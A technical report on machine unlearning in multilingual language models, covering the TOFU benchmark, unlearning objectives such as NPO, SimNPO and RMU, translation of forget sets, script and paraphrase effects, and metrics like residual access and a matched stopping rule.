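# Unlearning Across Languages: Translated Forget Sets, Language Weighting and Transfer to Untrained Languages

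## Unlearning and why language matters to it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. This report covers large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing and memorise some of it. Most unlearning research has used English data and English test questions. These models, however, answer in many languages, and a model that no longer gives a fact in English may still give it when asked in Russian or Hindi. Multilingual unlearning aims to make unlearning work across languages.

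### What people want removed

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people demand the deletion of their data, and Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, interpret that right as covering data held in machine-learning models. A language model has no separate record of a person to delete, as a database does, because its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, together encode everything it learned.

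Copyrighted text raises the same difficulty. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the Harry Potter books as an example of text a model might reproduce from memory. Choi and colleagues use *The Little Prince*, which a model may have memorised in several translations.

Unlearning hazardous knowledge aims to remove a whole field of expertise on the basis of a sample of documents. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They argue for unlearning because a clever prompt can extract this knowledge from a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but not from a model that lacks it. A privacy request, by contrast, concerns a few facts about one person, and much of the multilingual work deals with facts of that kind.

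The clean solution is to remove the unwanted data and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning and treat it as the gold standard. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that it requires the full original training set and as much computing as a full training run. A company that regularly receives deletion requests would have to retrain repeatedly. Nearly all work on language models therefore uses approximate unlearning, which trains the existing model a little further with an objective designed to undo some of what it learned.

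The forget set holds the examples whose content the model must no longer reproduce, and the retain set holds the examples whose content it must keep. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on a small, chosen data set. The fine-tuned model has learned both sets but has not yet gone through unlearning. The retain-only oracle is a comparison model that learned from the retain set alone.

The oracle matters because the right target for forgetting is rarely zero. A model that has never been trained on anything about an author with an Azerbaijani name will still put some probability on Baku as the birthplace. An unlearned model that puts none there is behaving unusually, which could itself reveal information. In practice nobody has such an oracle, since anyone who had one could simply deploy it. Experimenters get one by fine-tuning an existing model on some new facts, which takes little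 enough compute that they can repeat it without the forget set to produce the oracle. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) did this for 103 fine-tuned models, with a matching oracle for each. Its main measure, residual access, is the share of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the oracle that remains after unlearning.

### TOFU, the common test bed

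Most of these experiments use invented facts. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each, or 4,000 pairs in all. Its three forget sets cover 2, 10 and 20 authors (1, 5 and 10 percent), or 40, 200 and 400 pairs. The remaining authors form the retain set.

When Maini and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to invent authors without constraints, it produced birth years clustered in the 1970s and books full of "echoes" and "whispers", which suggested that it was reproducing patterns from its own training data. They then fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and had GPT-4 fill in the rest. Such care gives the experimenter control, because if a fact exists nowhere else, the experimenter knows exactly where a model learned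 it and how often. Maini and colleagues compare the situation to that of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

TOFU scores an unlearned model on two axes. *Forget quality* compares it with the oracle. For each forget question, the benchmark computes how probable several wrong answers are under each model, relative to a paraphrase of the right answer. A statistical test then compares the distributions of these ratios for the two models, and its p-value is the score. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the distributions, and a value below 0.05 means it easily detects one. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general world facts, so a very low score on any one of them sharply lowers the total.

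The design also suits multilingual work, because the model first learns the facts during fine-tuning and the experimenter can choose the language it learns them in. Translating the questions and answers item by item then gives a parallel forget set, which states the same facts in several languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) extended TOFU in this way to Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Skow and colleagues used TOFU as a building block for a benchmark of 174 language–script pairs.

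TOFU is also easier than a real unlearning request. It provides the exact forget and retain sets, while someone handling a real request would first have to find the relevant documents, probably in several languages. It is unclear whether a model stores a fact learned over five passes of fine-tuning in the same way as one learned over a whole pretraining run (the long first phase of training on general text).

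### The training objectives

An unlearning run usually minimises the sum of a forget loss on the forget set $D_f$ and $\lambda$ times a retain loss on the retain set $D_r$. A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to answer $y$ after question $x$, and ordinary training raises the log of that probability for correct answers.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set:

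$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Minimising this loss makes the correct answer less and less likely. The loss has no lower bound, so it can keep falling after the model has forgotten the fact. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained with pure gradient ascent soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

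GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term pulls the model back towards usefulness, though the first remains without a floor.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, comes from the work of making chatbots follow human preferences. It trains on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. For unlearning, the preferred answer $y^+$ is some version of "I don't know" and the answer to avoid, $y^-$, is the true one:

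$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss makes refusal more likely relative to the true answer. Maini and colleagues found this objective unstable and instead used ordinary training on "I don't know" answers plus the retain set. Xiang and colleagues made DPO their main method, partly because a model that has learned to refuse is less likely to invent a replacement fact. A multilingual run also needs refusals in each language.

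Negative preference optimisation, NPO, is what remains of DPO after removing the preferred answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss cannot fall below zero. Each example's gradient equals the gradient-ascent one multiplied by $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, which slows unlearning. With $\beta=1$, an answer at a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

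Fan and colleagues objected that the comparison with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ spreads the effort badly. On TOFU, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the forget answers and only 0.58 on the shorter half. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

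The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero. Short answers, which NPO tends to leave half forgotten, get more of the push early in the run.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, RMU, ignores the output probabilities and works on the model's internal activations. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations at one chosen layer:

$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

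In this formula, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction chosen once before training, and $c$ sets its length (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). Training scrambles the activations for forget-set text and preserves those for retain-set text. The layer is adjustable, and its choice is of particular interest for multilingual work because some layers may represent a fact in a form that several languages share.

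Li and colleagues first presented the method under the name CUT. That version used a different target, a direction computed from the contrast between prompts that cast the model as a novice and prompts that cast it as an expert. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, CUT reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. It also unintentionally removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

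Fan and colleagues compared several of these objectives in English, using TOFU's 5 percent forget set and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The last column gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to questions about the authors it was supposed to retain.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
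| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" training | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

NPO and SimNPO do far better than the other methods at forgetting. The comparison comes from SimNPO's inventors, so the narrow gap between those two deserves less trust than their wide lead over the rest. The loss of utility looks small (0.58 against 0.62), but six of the nine scores behind it concern real authors and world facts. On the invented authors closest to the forgotten ones, the overlap fell by almost half, even though only one language was involved.

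### Four languages in one experiment

A multilingual unlearning experiment can involve up to four languages, while a monolingual one involves a single language that doesn't need to be named. Much confusion in the subject comes from conflating the languages in multilingual experiments.

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on an English profile of a fictional author born in Baku. English is the *acquisition language*. After a deletion request, the engineer runs NPO on a German translation of the profile, which makes German the *source language*, the language of the forget examples. A user later asks in Russian where the author comes from and requests the answer in Turkish. Russian is the *question language* and Turkish is the *answer language*. If the model writes "Bakü", the fact has leaked, even though neither fine-tuning nor unlearning used Russian or Turkish.

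Skow and colleagues call a pair of question and answer languages a route. A native route uses the same language for both, such as a Russian question with a Russian answer. Held-out languages have no forget examples and are used only for testing.

Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on TOFU in English, unlearned in German and tested in Russian. An automatic judge checked whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The score on the forget questions fell by 5 points, with a confidence interval of plus or minus 5. The fine-tuned model had scored only 15 in Russian before unlearning, against 93 in English, so there was little in Russian to forget. A small drop in a language can mean that unlearning failed to reach it, or that the model never properly learned the fact in that language. The score before unlearning is needed to tell which.

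The language of the question and the language of the answer do not matter equally. Skow and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over three families of models. The gain was 0.82 when both question and answer were in the fine-tuning language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were in another language. So a model that learned a fact about Baku in English will often give the English answer to a question in another language, but will much less often state the fact in that other language. A test that always keeps the question and answer in the same language therefore misses the combination more likely to reveal the fact.

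### The first multilingual result

A model may learn the same fact in several languages during ordinary pretraining, as with the text of *The Little Prince*, and the earliest work on the problem began with this case. In a preliminary experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Choi and colleagues used only English data to unlearn information from BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model. They then tested a range of languages for memorisation accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is the token that actually comes next. It barely fell outside English. They concluded that unlearning does not carry over from one language to another, and warned that attackers could use less common languages to extract information that the model no longer reveals in English. Their remedy, LingTea, trains on many languages together and adjusts its retain loss according to how well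 the original model handles each one.

The result drew attention to the question, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The main experiments used sentences from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark, with 32 of them as the forget set. Before any unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM scored 35.8 percent on the English sentences it was about to forget and 36.6 percent on English test sentences outside that set. A model that had memorised the forget sentences in particular should have done better on them. The measure seems to have mostly reflected general skill at predicting the next word, so it is not surprising that training a model to forget some English sentences leaves its French or Swahili intact. There was also no retain-only oracle to show what successful forgetting would have looked like. Later experiments with invented facts do not have these problems, and their results are less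 uniform. Xiang and colleagues found that transfer varies a great deal and is strongest between languages that share a script and a family.

Anyone who has to honour a deletion request in a multilingual model therefore has several choices to make before training begins. They must decide which languages to translate the forget set into, and whether the translations are good enough to train on. They must also decide whether to train on one source language, a few or all of them, how to weight them, and whether to update the whole model or only certain layers. Finally, they must choose which routes to test and when to stop. Training on every language is not a safe default, because Skow and colleagues found that it did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing across languages.

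## Translating the forget set and checking the translation

Suppose a deletion request lists facts in English. To unlearn those facts in Russian and Hindi as well, an engineer needs a parallel forget set, usually made by translating the English one. Translation errors are hard to correct later, because a model trained to forget a mistranslated fact may still give the real one.

### The steps in order

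The engineer first decides which unit of text should match across languages. TOFU uses question-and-answer pairs, which suit requests about individual people because each pair holds a few checkable facts. Choi and colleagues used single sentences in one experiment and short factual statements in another. For news articles or books, the natural unit is the document, but translators merge and reorder sentences, so a passage from the middle of one version may have no exact counterpart in another.

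Some content is hard to match across languages. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used versions of TOFU and SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities, in ten languages, including English. In one SeeGULL question about the nationality of a "wealthy" person, the stereotyped answer is South Korean. A correct Hindi translation of that question doesn't guarantee that the stereotype exists in Hindi text. They found that the original model's bias differed between languages, which made it hard to tell how much of the later change came from unlearning.

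The next step is to keep the translation from changing names and numbers. A question about a person usually identifies them by name, so changing the name can make it a question about someone else. In examples from Farashah and colleagues, the surname of the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti becomes Al-Koweïtien in French, as if it were an adjective of nationality, and al-Kuwait in Indonesian. A French user who has read about him would use the original surname when asking about him.

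Skow and colleagues handled this with placeholders, meaningless codes that stand in for protected strings during translation. They prompted the translating model to keep every code unchanged and in its original order. Keeping the order could cause trouble, since the natural order in a Japanese or Turkish sentence often differs from English. Someone also has to decide how to write names in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. A Russian user would probably type a name in Cyrillic, so a forget set that keeps it in Latin letters would train the model on a form that few people use.

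The engineer then translates the forget and retain sets, keeping the same split in every language, as Xiang and colleagues did. If an author were in the German forget set and the French retain set, one part of the loss would reinforce the facts that the other part is meant to remove. Translating each question together with its answer also helps. Skow and colleagues did this and told the model not to alter the relation between the two.

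The amount of text grows quickly with the number of languages. TOFU's 10 percent split has 400 forget pairs, which makes 2,400 in six languages and 69,600 in all 174 language–script combinations of Skow and colleagues' benchmark. The matching retain set has 3,600 pairs, or 21,600 in six languages and 626,400 in 174. Adding a language takes more than translation, and checking may be the harder part to arrange. A native speaker who spends a minute on each pair could read 400 pairs in under seven hours, but few organisations could find a native speaker for every language.

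Held-out languages still need translated test questions, though a sample is often enough. Skow and colleagues used 50 forget facts for each combination of languages to rank languages by how well they took up new facts. At that sample size, one set of facts in 174 versions comes to 8,700 pairs.

The last step is to screen the translations and exclude from training any language whose translations fail. People can still ask the model questions in an excluded language, so the engineer should test it in that language too if anyone can supply usable questions.

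### Where parallel text comes from

Engineers don't need to translate the forget set if they draw it from an existing parallel corpus. FLORES-200 has the same sentences in 206 languages by Choi and colleagues' count, and BMLAMA-53 has factual statements in all of its 53 languages. Choi and colleagues used ten languages from FLORES-200 and nine from BMLAMA-53, limited by what their models supported. They chose these corpora because good parallel text is rare in specialised domains. Neither corpus contains private or copyrighted material, so an actual deletion request would almost never concern a sentence in either.

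Machine translation works on any forget set. Farashah and colleagues used Google Translate and then asked native speakers to check 100 sampled items in each language. The speakers judged the meaning accurate and suggested only small stylistic changes. Farashah and colleagues add that the sentences are very short, which makes them easier to translate.

That check suggests the translations are generally good, but it can miss errors. If a random sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the usual 95 percent bound), or about 120 of TOFU's 4,000 pairs. The forget set used by Farashah and colleagues had only 40 pairs per language, few enough for a speaker of each language to read them all.

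Their fine-tuned model had a utility of 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Hindi, and English scored highest throughout. They note that the gap could come from the model's weaker Hindi or from the English text being the original, and that neither the check nor the experiment can separate the two.

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google. Their target languages, such as Russian and Turkish, all have a lot of text online, so translation quality is probably less of a concern than it would be for Hausa or Wolof.

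Human translations of real documents are the scarcest kind of translated forget set. Skow and colleagues took 100 news pages in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese from LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), a collection with human translations. Their method of choosing source languages helped less on these documents than on invented facts.

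| Parallel text | Used by | Unit | Languages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Choi and colleagues | Sentence | 10 | Existing corpus |
| BMLAMA-53 | Choi and colleagues | Factual statement | 9 | Existing corpus |
| TOFU | Farashah and colleagues | Question and answer | 10 | Google Translate |
| TOFU | Xiang and colleagues | Question and answer | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| TOFU | Skow and colleagues | Question and answer | 174 language–script pairs | GPT-5.2-chat |
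| LORELEI | Skow and colleagues | News document | 8 | Human translators |

### Screening at a large scale

With 174 language–script pairs, Skow and colleagues could not have native speakers check everything. They began by comparing nine candidate translators, eight from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek, with NLLB-200, an openly available 2022 translation system covering about 200 languages. For each English pair, another language model, GPT-5.4, compared unlabeled translations from the candidate and NLLB-200 and picked the better one.

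GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8 percent of these comparisons on average across 40 languages. GPT-5 won 94.4 percent, though on only 30 languages, and the weakest candidate won 82.4 percent. The judge also graded each translation from 1 to 5 on four criteria. GPT-5.2-chat's average lead over NLLB was 2.47 points for fluency, 1.99 for meaning, 1.59 for consistency of the answer and 1.04 for names and numbers. Its lead was largest in Chinese and smallest in Igbo.

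These comparisons are a reasonable way to choose a translator, but Skow and colleagues acknowledge that beating NLLB does not establish absolute quality. The judge also comes from the same company as the winning translator, and language models may favour text that resembles their own. The comparisons cover only 40 languages, which leaves out at least 134 of the 174 versions.

Skow and colleagues therefore also checked the translations themselves with COMETKiwi, a model that estimates a translation's quality from the original and the translation, without a correct version to compare against. They used the score directly and also subtracted from it the score of NLLB's translation of the same text.

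For back-translation, they used NLLB to translate the text back into English and compared the result with the original. One comparison used chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words two texts share. The other measured how closely the two texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, pointed in the same direction. Across the 54 languages they plot, the median chrF++ score was 69.5 and the median embedding similarity was 0.955. For the last check, they measured the share of pairs for which translation failed or returned a malformed record.

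For the first four checks, a language counted as an outlier if its score fell below

$$\text{cutoff}=\text{median}-3\times1.4826\times\text{MAD}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the languages' scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. A cutoff based on MAD hardly moves when a few languages score very badly, unlike one based on the standard deviation. Skow and colleagues used a fixed limit of 50 percent for failed pairs.

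| Check | A language is flagged if | Languages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi score | below 0.301 | 0 |
| COMETKiwi score minus NLLB's score | below −0.062 | 1 |
| Back-translation, chrF++ | below 42.8 | 4 |
| Back-translation, embedding similarity | below 0.789 | 7 |
| Failed pairs | above 50 percent | 19 |

Skow and colleagues pruned a language if it was an outlier on two or more checks. They pruned Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian, which only made these languages ineligible for fine-tuning. Central Kanuri in Arabic script, Jingpho and Southwestern Dinka were outliers on one check and stayed eligible. Minangkabau in Arabic script and romanised Modern Standard Arabic had no NLLB results to check. Another 152 languages had no recorded issues. These groups add up to 161, which leaves 13 of the 174 languages unaccounted for.

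The screen was lenient. The classification ignored failed pairs, so at least 15 of the 19 languages over the 50 percent limit were not pruned. The outlier rule also compares languages with one another rather than testing whether each translation is good. More than half the benchmark's languages are low-resource, meaning little training text exists in them, and their uneven scores widen the spread and lower the cutoff. As a result, a language could score less than half the median COMETKiwi score of 0.768 and still pass.

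### What the checks miss in low-resource languages

Skow and colleagues say that translation quality is hard to assess in these languages because good evaluation data is so scarce. COMETKiwi was trained on human ratings of translations, and its scores are least reliable in languages with few such ratings. The same is true of a language model used as a judge.

A low back-translation score may come from the translation into Fon or from NLLB's translation back into English, and the score alone can't show which. Tosk Albanian, the only pruned language that isn't low-resource, may have failed because of the translation back into English. A high score can also be misleading, because an English phrase left untranslated comes back intact and raises the score. NLLB may also turn an odd word choice back into normal English, hiding a problem that a native speaker would notice.

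A correct translation may still be of little use if the model being unlearned can't read it. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 28.1 percent in Hausa, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But after fine-tuning on TOFU in six languages including Hausa, the same model gave at least 75 percent of the tested answers in full in each language, so a model can apparently learn to recite answers in a language it hardly understands.

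Translation errors are difficult to detect in experiments with translated TOFU because researchers use the same translations to teach the model the facts, to unlearn them and to test the result. If the Hausa version gives the wrong birthplace, the model learns it, unlearns it and passes the test. A deployed model would have learned the right birthplace from ordinary text, so the faulty forget set would target a different string. Good results on a translated benchmark are therefore weak evidence that the translations were good enough for a real unlearning request.

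### Script is a separate choice

Many languages have more than one written form. Hindi speakers write in Devanagari, the standard script, and also in Latin letters, especially when typing. The two forms have the same words and grammar, but a language model receives different tokens for each.

Skow and colleagues tested whether the script of the questions matters by unlearning facts with Hindi questions in one script and then asking them in both. The answers stayed in Devanagari. One question was which genre the fictional author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning with romanised questions, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari, so the model still had the fact almost intact.

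The full experiment had 16 runs, covering two model families, two random seeds, two unlearning methods and both training scripts. It measured the matched-form advantage. $\Delta(f,g)$ is the rise in the answer's negative log-likelihood after unlearning in script $f$ and testing in script $g$, where N is native and R is romanised. A larger rise means stronger suppression.

$$A=\tfrac12\big[\Delta(N,N)+\Delta(R,R)\big]-\tfrac12\big[\Delta(N,R)+\Delta(R,N)\big]$$

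If answers to romanised questions were easier to suppress in general, that would raise both halves of the formula equally and cancel out. The formula therefore isolates the benefit of testing in the script used for unlearning, which was 6.05 for SimNPO (95 percent interval 5.83 to 6.27) and 8.26 for RMU (7.66 to 8.80). With natural logarithms, those differences correspond to factors of roughly 420 and 3,900 in likelihood.

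These effects are very large for a change of alphabet. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular forms of a question more than its meaning. All runs lasted 100 updates, so longer training might narrow or widen the gap. The romanised text in their example uses a scholarly system with accents (*Mujhē batāiē*), while people typing casually usually leave the accents out and spell less consistently. The forget set would need to cover casual spelling as well.

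Engineers should therefore plan for each language–script pair separately. They should not assume that a Hindi forget set in Devanagari covers romanised Hindi until someone has tested it, and the same applies to other languages written in two scripts.

### Wording matters within one language too

If changing the alphabet can bring back an unlearned fact, rewording the question might too. Skow and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to paraphrase TOFU's English questions according to a typology of 25 forms, one of which leaves the question unchanged as a control. Not every form suits every question, so the 4,000 questions yielded 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 each. They translated a selection from seven types into 40 languages, with 1,690 rows per language.

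They then ranked the English paraphrase types by how often the correct answer was more likely under each type than under a competing paraphrase of the same question. After SimNPO, changes of modal verb (words such as "can" and "might") ranked highest, at 67.6 percent of comparisons. Next were changes in how clauses nest inside one another, at 58.8 percent, and changes of sentence type, such as turning a question into a command, at 58.1 percent. Changes of word order ranked last of the nine types, at 41.7 percent. In one example, the answer had a likelihood of 0.827 after unlearning when the prompt was "Tell me the full name of the author", compared with 0.621 for the version beginning "What is".

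The ranking is weaker evidence than the Hindi result. Modal-verb paraphrases had already won 77.7 percent of comparisons before unlearning, so they were good at drawing out answers from the start, and their lead shrank during unlearning. That type also covers only 28 questions and answers. The clause and sentence-type changes are stronger evidence because their win rates rose by about four points each during unlearning. A win rate also doesn't measure how much of the fact remains accessible.

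Even so, testing only the exact questions used for unlearning will probably overstate how much the model has forgotten. Adding commands to the questions in the forget set is an obvious precaution, but a ranking of leaks doesn't show that training on them would stop them. It also means more translation. Translating all 52,916 paraphrases into 40 languages would take about 2.1 million translations, compared with the 67,600 rows in the selection that Skow and colleagues translated.

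### Do parallel translations flatter the results?

All language versions of a translated benchmark state the same facts in the same order and with the same amount of detail, because they come from one English text. Russian and German newspaper articles written independently about the same person would differ in both detail and phrasing. If unlearning depends on surface form, as the Hindi experiment suggests, forgetting may spread more easily between close translations than between articles written separately.

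Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their translations may be highly parallel, but say they chose this deliberately because keeping the content identical prevents differences in wording, specificity or difficulty from being mistaken for differences between languages. They also argue that the setting is realistic for documents that exist in several languages and repeat the same sensitive information almost line by line.

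Their first argument is persuasive for comparisons between languages. If forgetting spreads from English to German more than from English to Chinese, identical content makes it easier to attribute the difference to the languages, provided the translations are about equally good. The argument is less persuasive for the absolute amount of transfer, which could be lower on naturally written text. The second argument holds for official notices or translated books, but less well for personal information, since different people may have written about someone in different languages without seeing each other's text.

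None of the parallel data described here fully resolves the objection. LORELEI replaces machine translation with human translation, but its versions are still based on the same articles. FAME, a fictional-actor benchmark that Skow and colleagues cite, addresses a different question because it has separate forget targets for each language.

Close translation probably makes transfer easier. If so, findings that forgetting failed to spread are more trustworthy than findings that it spread, because the failures occurred under favourable conditions. Researchers could measure how much close translation inflates transfer by giving native speakers a list of the facts, asking them to write questions without seeing the English, and testing the unlearned model on both those questions and the translated ones.

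## Measuring forgetting in every language and deciding when to stop

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to see how far the model's score on the test questions falls in each language. But a raw drop means little without the score before unlearning, as the small drop in Russian showed earlier. When Xiang and colleagues unlearned the same facts in English instead of German, the model lost 90 points in English and only 9 in Russian, but these drops were 97 percent and 60 percent of its starting scores.

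A large drop in the score can mislead too. A model that now produces gibberish never names anyone's birthplace, so a test that counts correct answers gives it a perfect result for forgetting. The tester needs to know the model's score before unlearning and the score it would get if it had never seen the facts.

### Residual access

Residual access uses both of those reference points. For a given route, Skow and colleagues average the probability that each model gives the correct answers, and compute

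$$R=\frac{p_U-p_O}{p_{FT}-p_O}$$

where $p_{FT}$ belongs to the fine-tuned model, $p_O$ to the retain-only oracle and $p_U$ to the unlearned model. Suppose these are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.50. Then $R=0.40/0.80=0.5$, so half of the advantage that the model gained by training on the facts is still there. If unlearning pushed the probability down to 0.02 instead, $R$ would be −0.1. A negative value means that the model now finds the correct answer less likely than a model that never saw it, which is a sign of over-forgetting.

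Each $p$ is an average over many facts, so an $R$ of 0.5 could mean that the model half suppressed every fact, or that it lost half the facts and kept the rest. In the second case, the unlearning did nothing for people whose facts the model kept.

Averaging over languages can hide just as much. After unlearning with GradDiff in the language of fine-tuning, removal ($1-R$, as a percentage) on native routes in other languages averaged 110.5 percent, but the worst language still had 26.2 percent of its access left on average. Over-forgetting in some languages had cancelled out the leftover access in others, so a tester should report the worst language alongside the mean.

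The formula becomes unstable when the fine-tuned model has barely learned the facts, so that $p_{FT}$ is close to $p_O$. With $p_{FT}=0.12$ and $p_O=0.10$, an unlearned probability of 0.10 gives $R=0$, 0.11 gives 0.5, and 0.13 gives 1.5. A change of 0.01 in that probability, which could easily be noise, changes $R$ by 0.5, compared with about 0.01 in the earlier example.

Skow and colleagues therefore exclude routes with too little to forget when they look for the worst languages. An eligible route must have a $p_{FT}$ of at least 0.10 and a gap between $p_{FT}$ and $p_O$ of at least 0.05. At that minimum gap, a change of 0.01 still moves $R$ by 0.2, so results near the threshold remain unreliable.

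The thresholds also reduce the number of languages that the results describe. In one comparison, all 173 alternatives to the fine-tuning language qualified when only the question changed language. When the answer changed too, between 36 and 117 qualified, depending on the model. One model, fine-tuned in Armenian, had no eligible native route in any other language. A claim about "174 languages" can therefore rest on far fewer when the answer must be in the user's own language.

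### The matched stopping rule

Unlearning changes the model in small updates, and the engineer can save a copy, called a checkpoint, after any of them. Early checkpoints have forgotten little and late ones may be damaged, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which method looks best.

Skow and colleagues choose it by measuring progress in each source language $\ell$ at checkpoint $t$:

$$\text{Progress}_{t,\ell}=\frac{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{t,\ell}}{p_{FT,\ell}-p_{O,\ell}+\epsilon}$$

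Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$, which prevents division by zero, progress is $1-R$ on the source language's native route. Training stops at the first checkpoint where mean progress over the source languages is at least 0.95 and no source language is below 0.90. If English, Arabic and Japanese are at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.89, the mean of 0.953 is high enough, but training continues because Japanese is below 0.90.

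Without such a rule, two runs of the same method can both give misleading results if one stops very early and the other very late. The early run appears to do little damage because it keeps nearly all of the retained facts, but only because it has barely changed the model. The late run scores low on forget questions in every language, which looks like good transfer of forgetting but may instead reflect damage to the model's ability to answer any question.

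Real comparisons have a milder form of this problem. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, compared their own method, UNLEARN, with six others on English TOFU. On the Llama 3 model, FLAT reached a forget quality of 0.084 and a model utility of 0.610, while UNLEARN reached 0.257 and 0.605. Of the two, only UNLEARN passed their threshold for forgetting. These results don't show whether FLAT is a weaker method or just needed a little more training, or how that training would have affected its utility.

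Differences between methods in other languages are easier to interpret when the methods are matched on forgetting in the source language. In the monolingual runs of Skow and colleagues, average removal in the source language was 97.2 percent for SimNPO and 100.2 percent for RMU. On native routes in other languages, it was 81.8 percent for SimNPO and 63.5 percent for RMU. RMU's lower removal in other languages can't be due to less forgetting in the source language, because its removal there was slightly higher than SimNPO's.

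The rule sets a minimum and no maximum, so a method that takes large steps can overshoot between two checkpoints. It also doesn't measure whether the model has forgotten the facts in held-out languages. Training past the stopping point might make the model forget more of the facts in those languages, but it would probably also damage its knowledge of retained facts.

Outside an experiment there is usually no oracle to supply $p_O$. One possible substitute is the probability that the model gives to correct answers about similar people it has never read about. This substitute would need testing, because a model's baseline probability of guessing correctly differs between a well-known author and an obscure one.

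### Ways to score an answer

Residual access and the stopping rule both use teacher-forced likelihood. The tester feeds the model the question and then the correct answer one token at a time, recording the probability the model assigns to each next token. Normalising for length keeps answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the method also works in languages it writes badly. It also detects partial suppression that a right-or-wrong score would miss.

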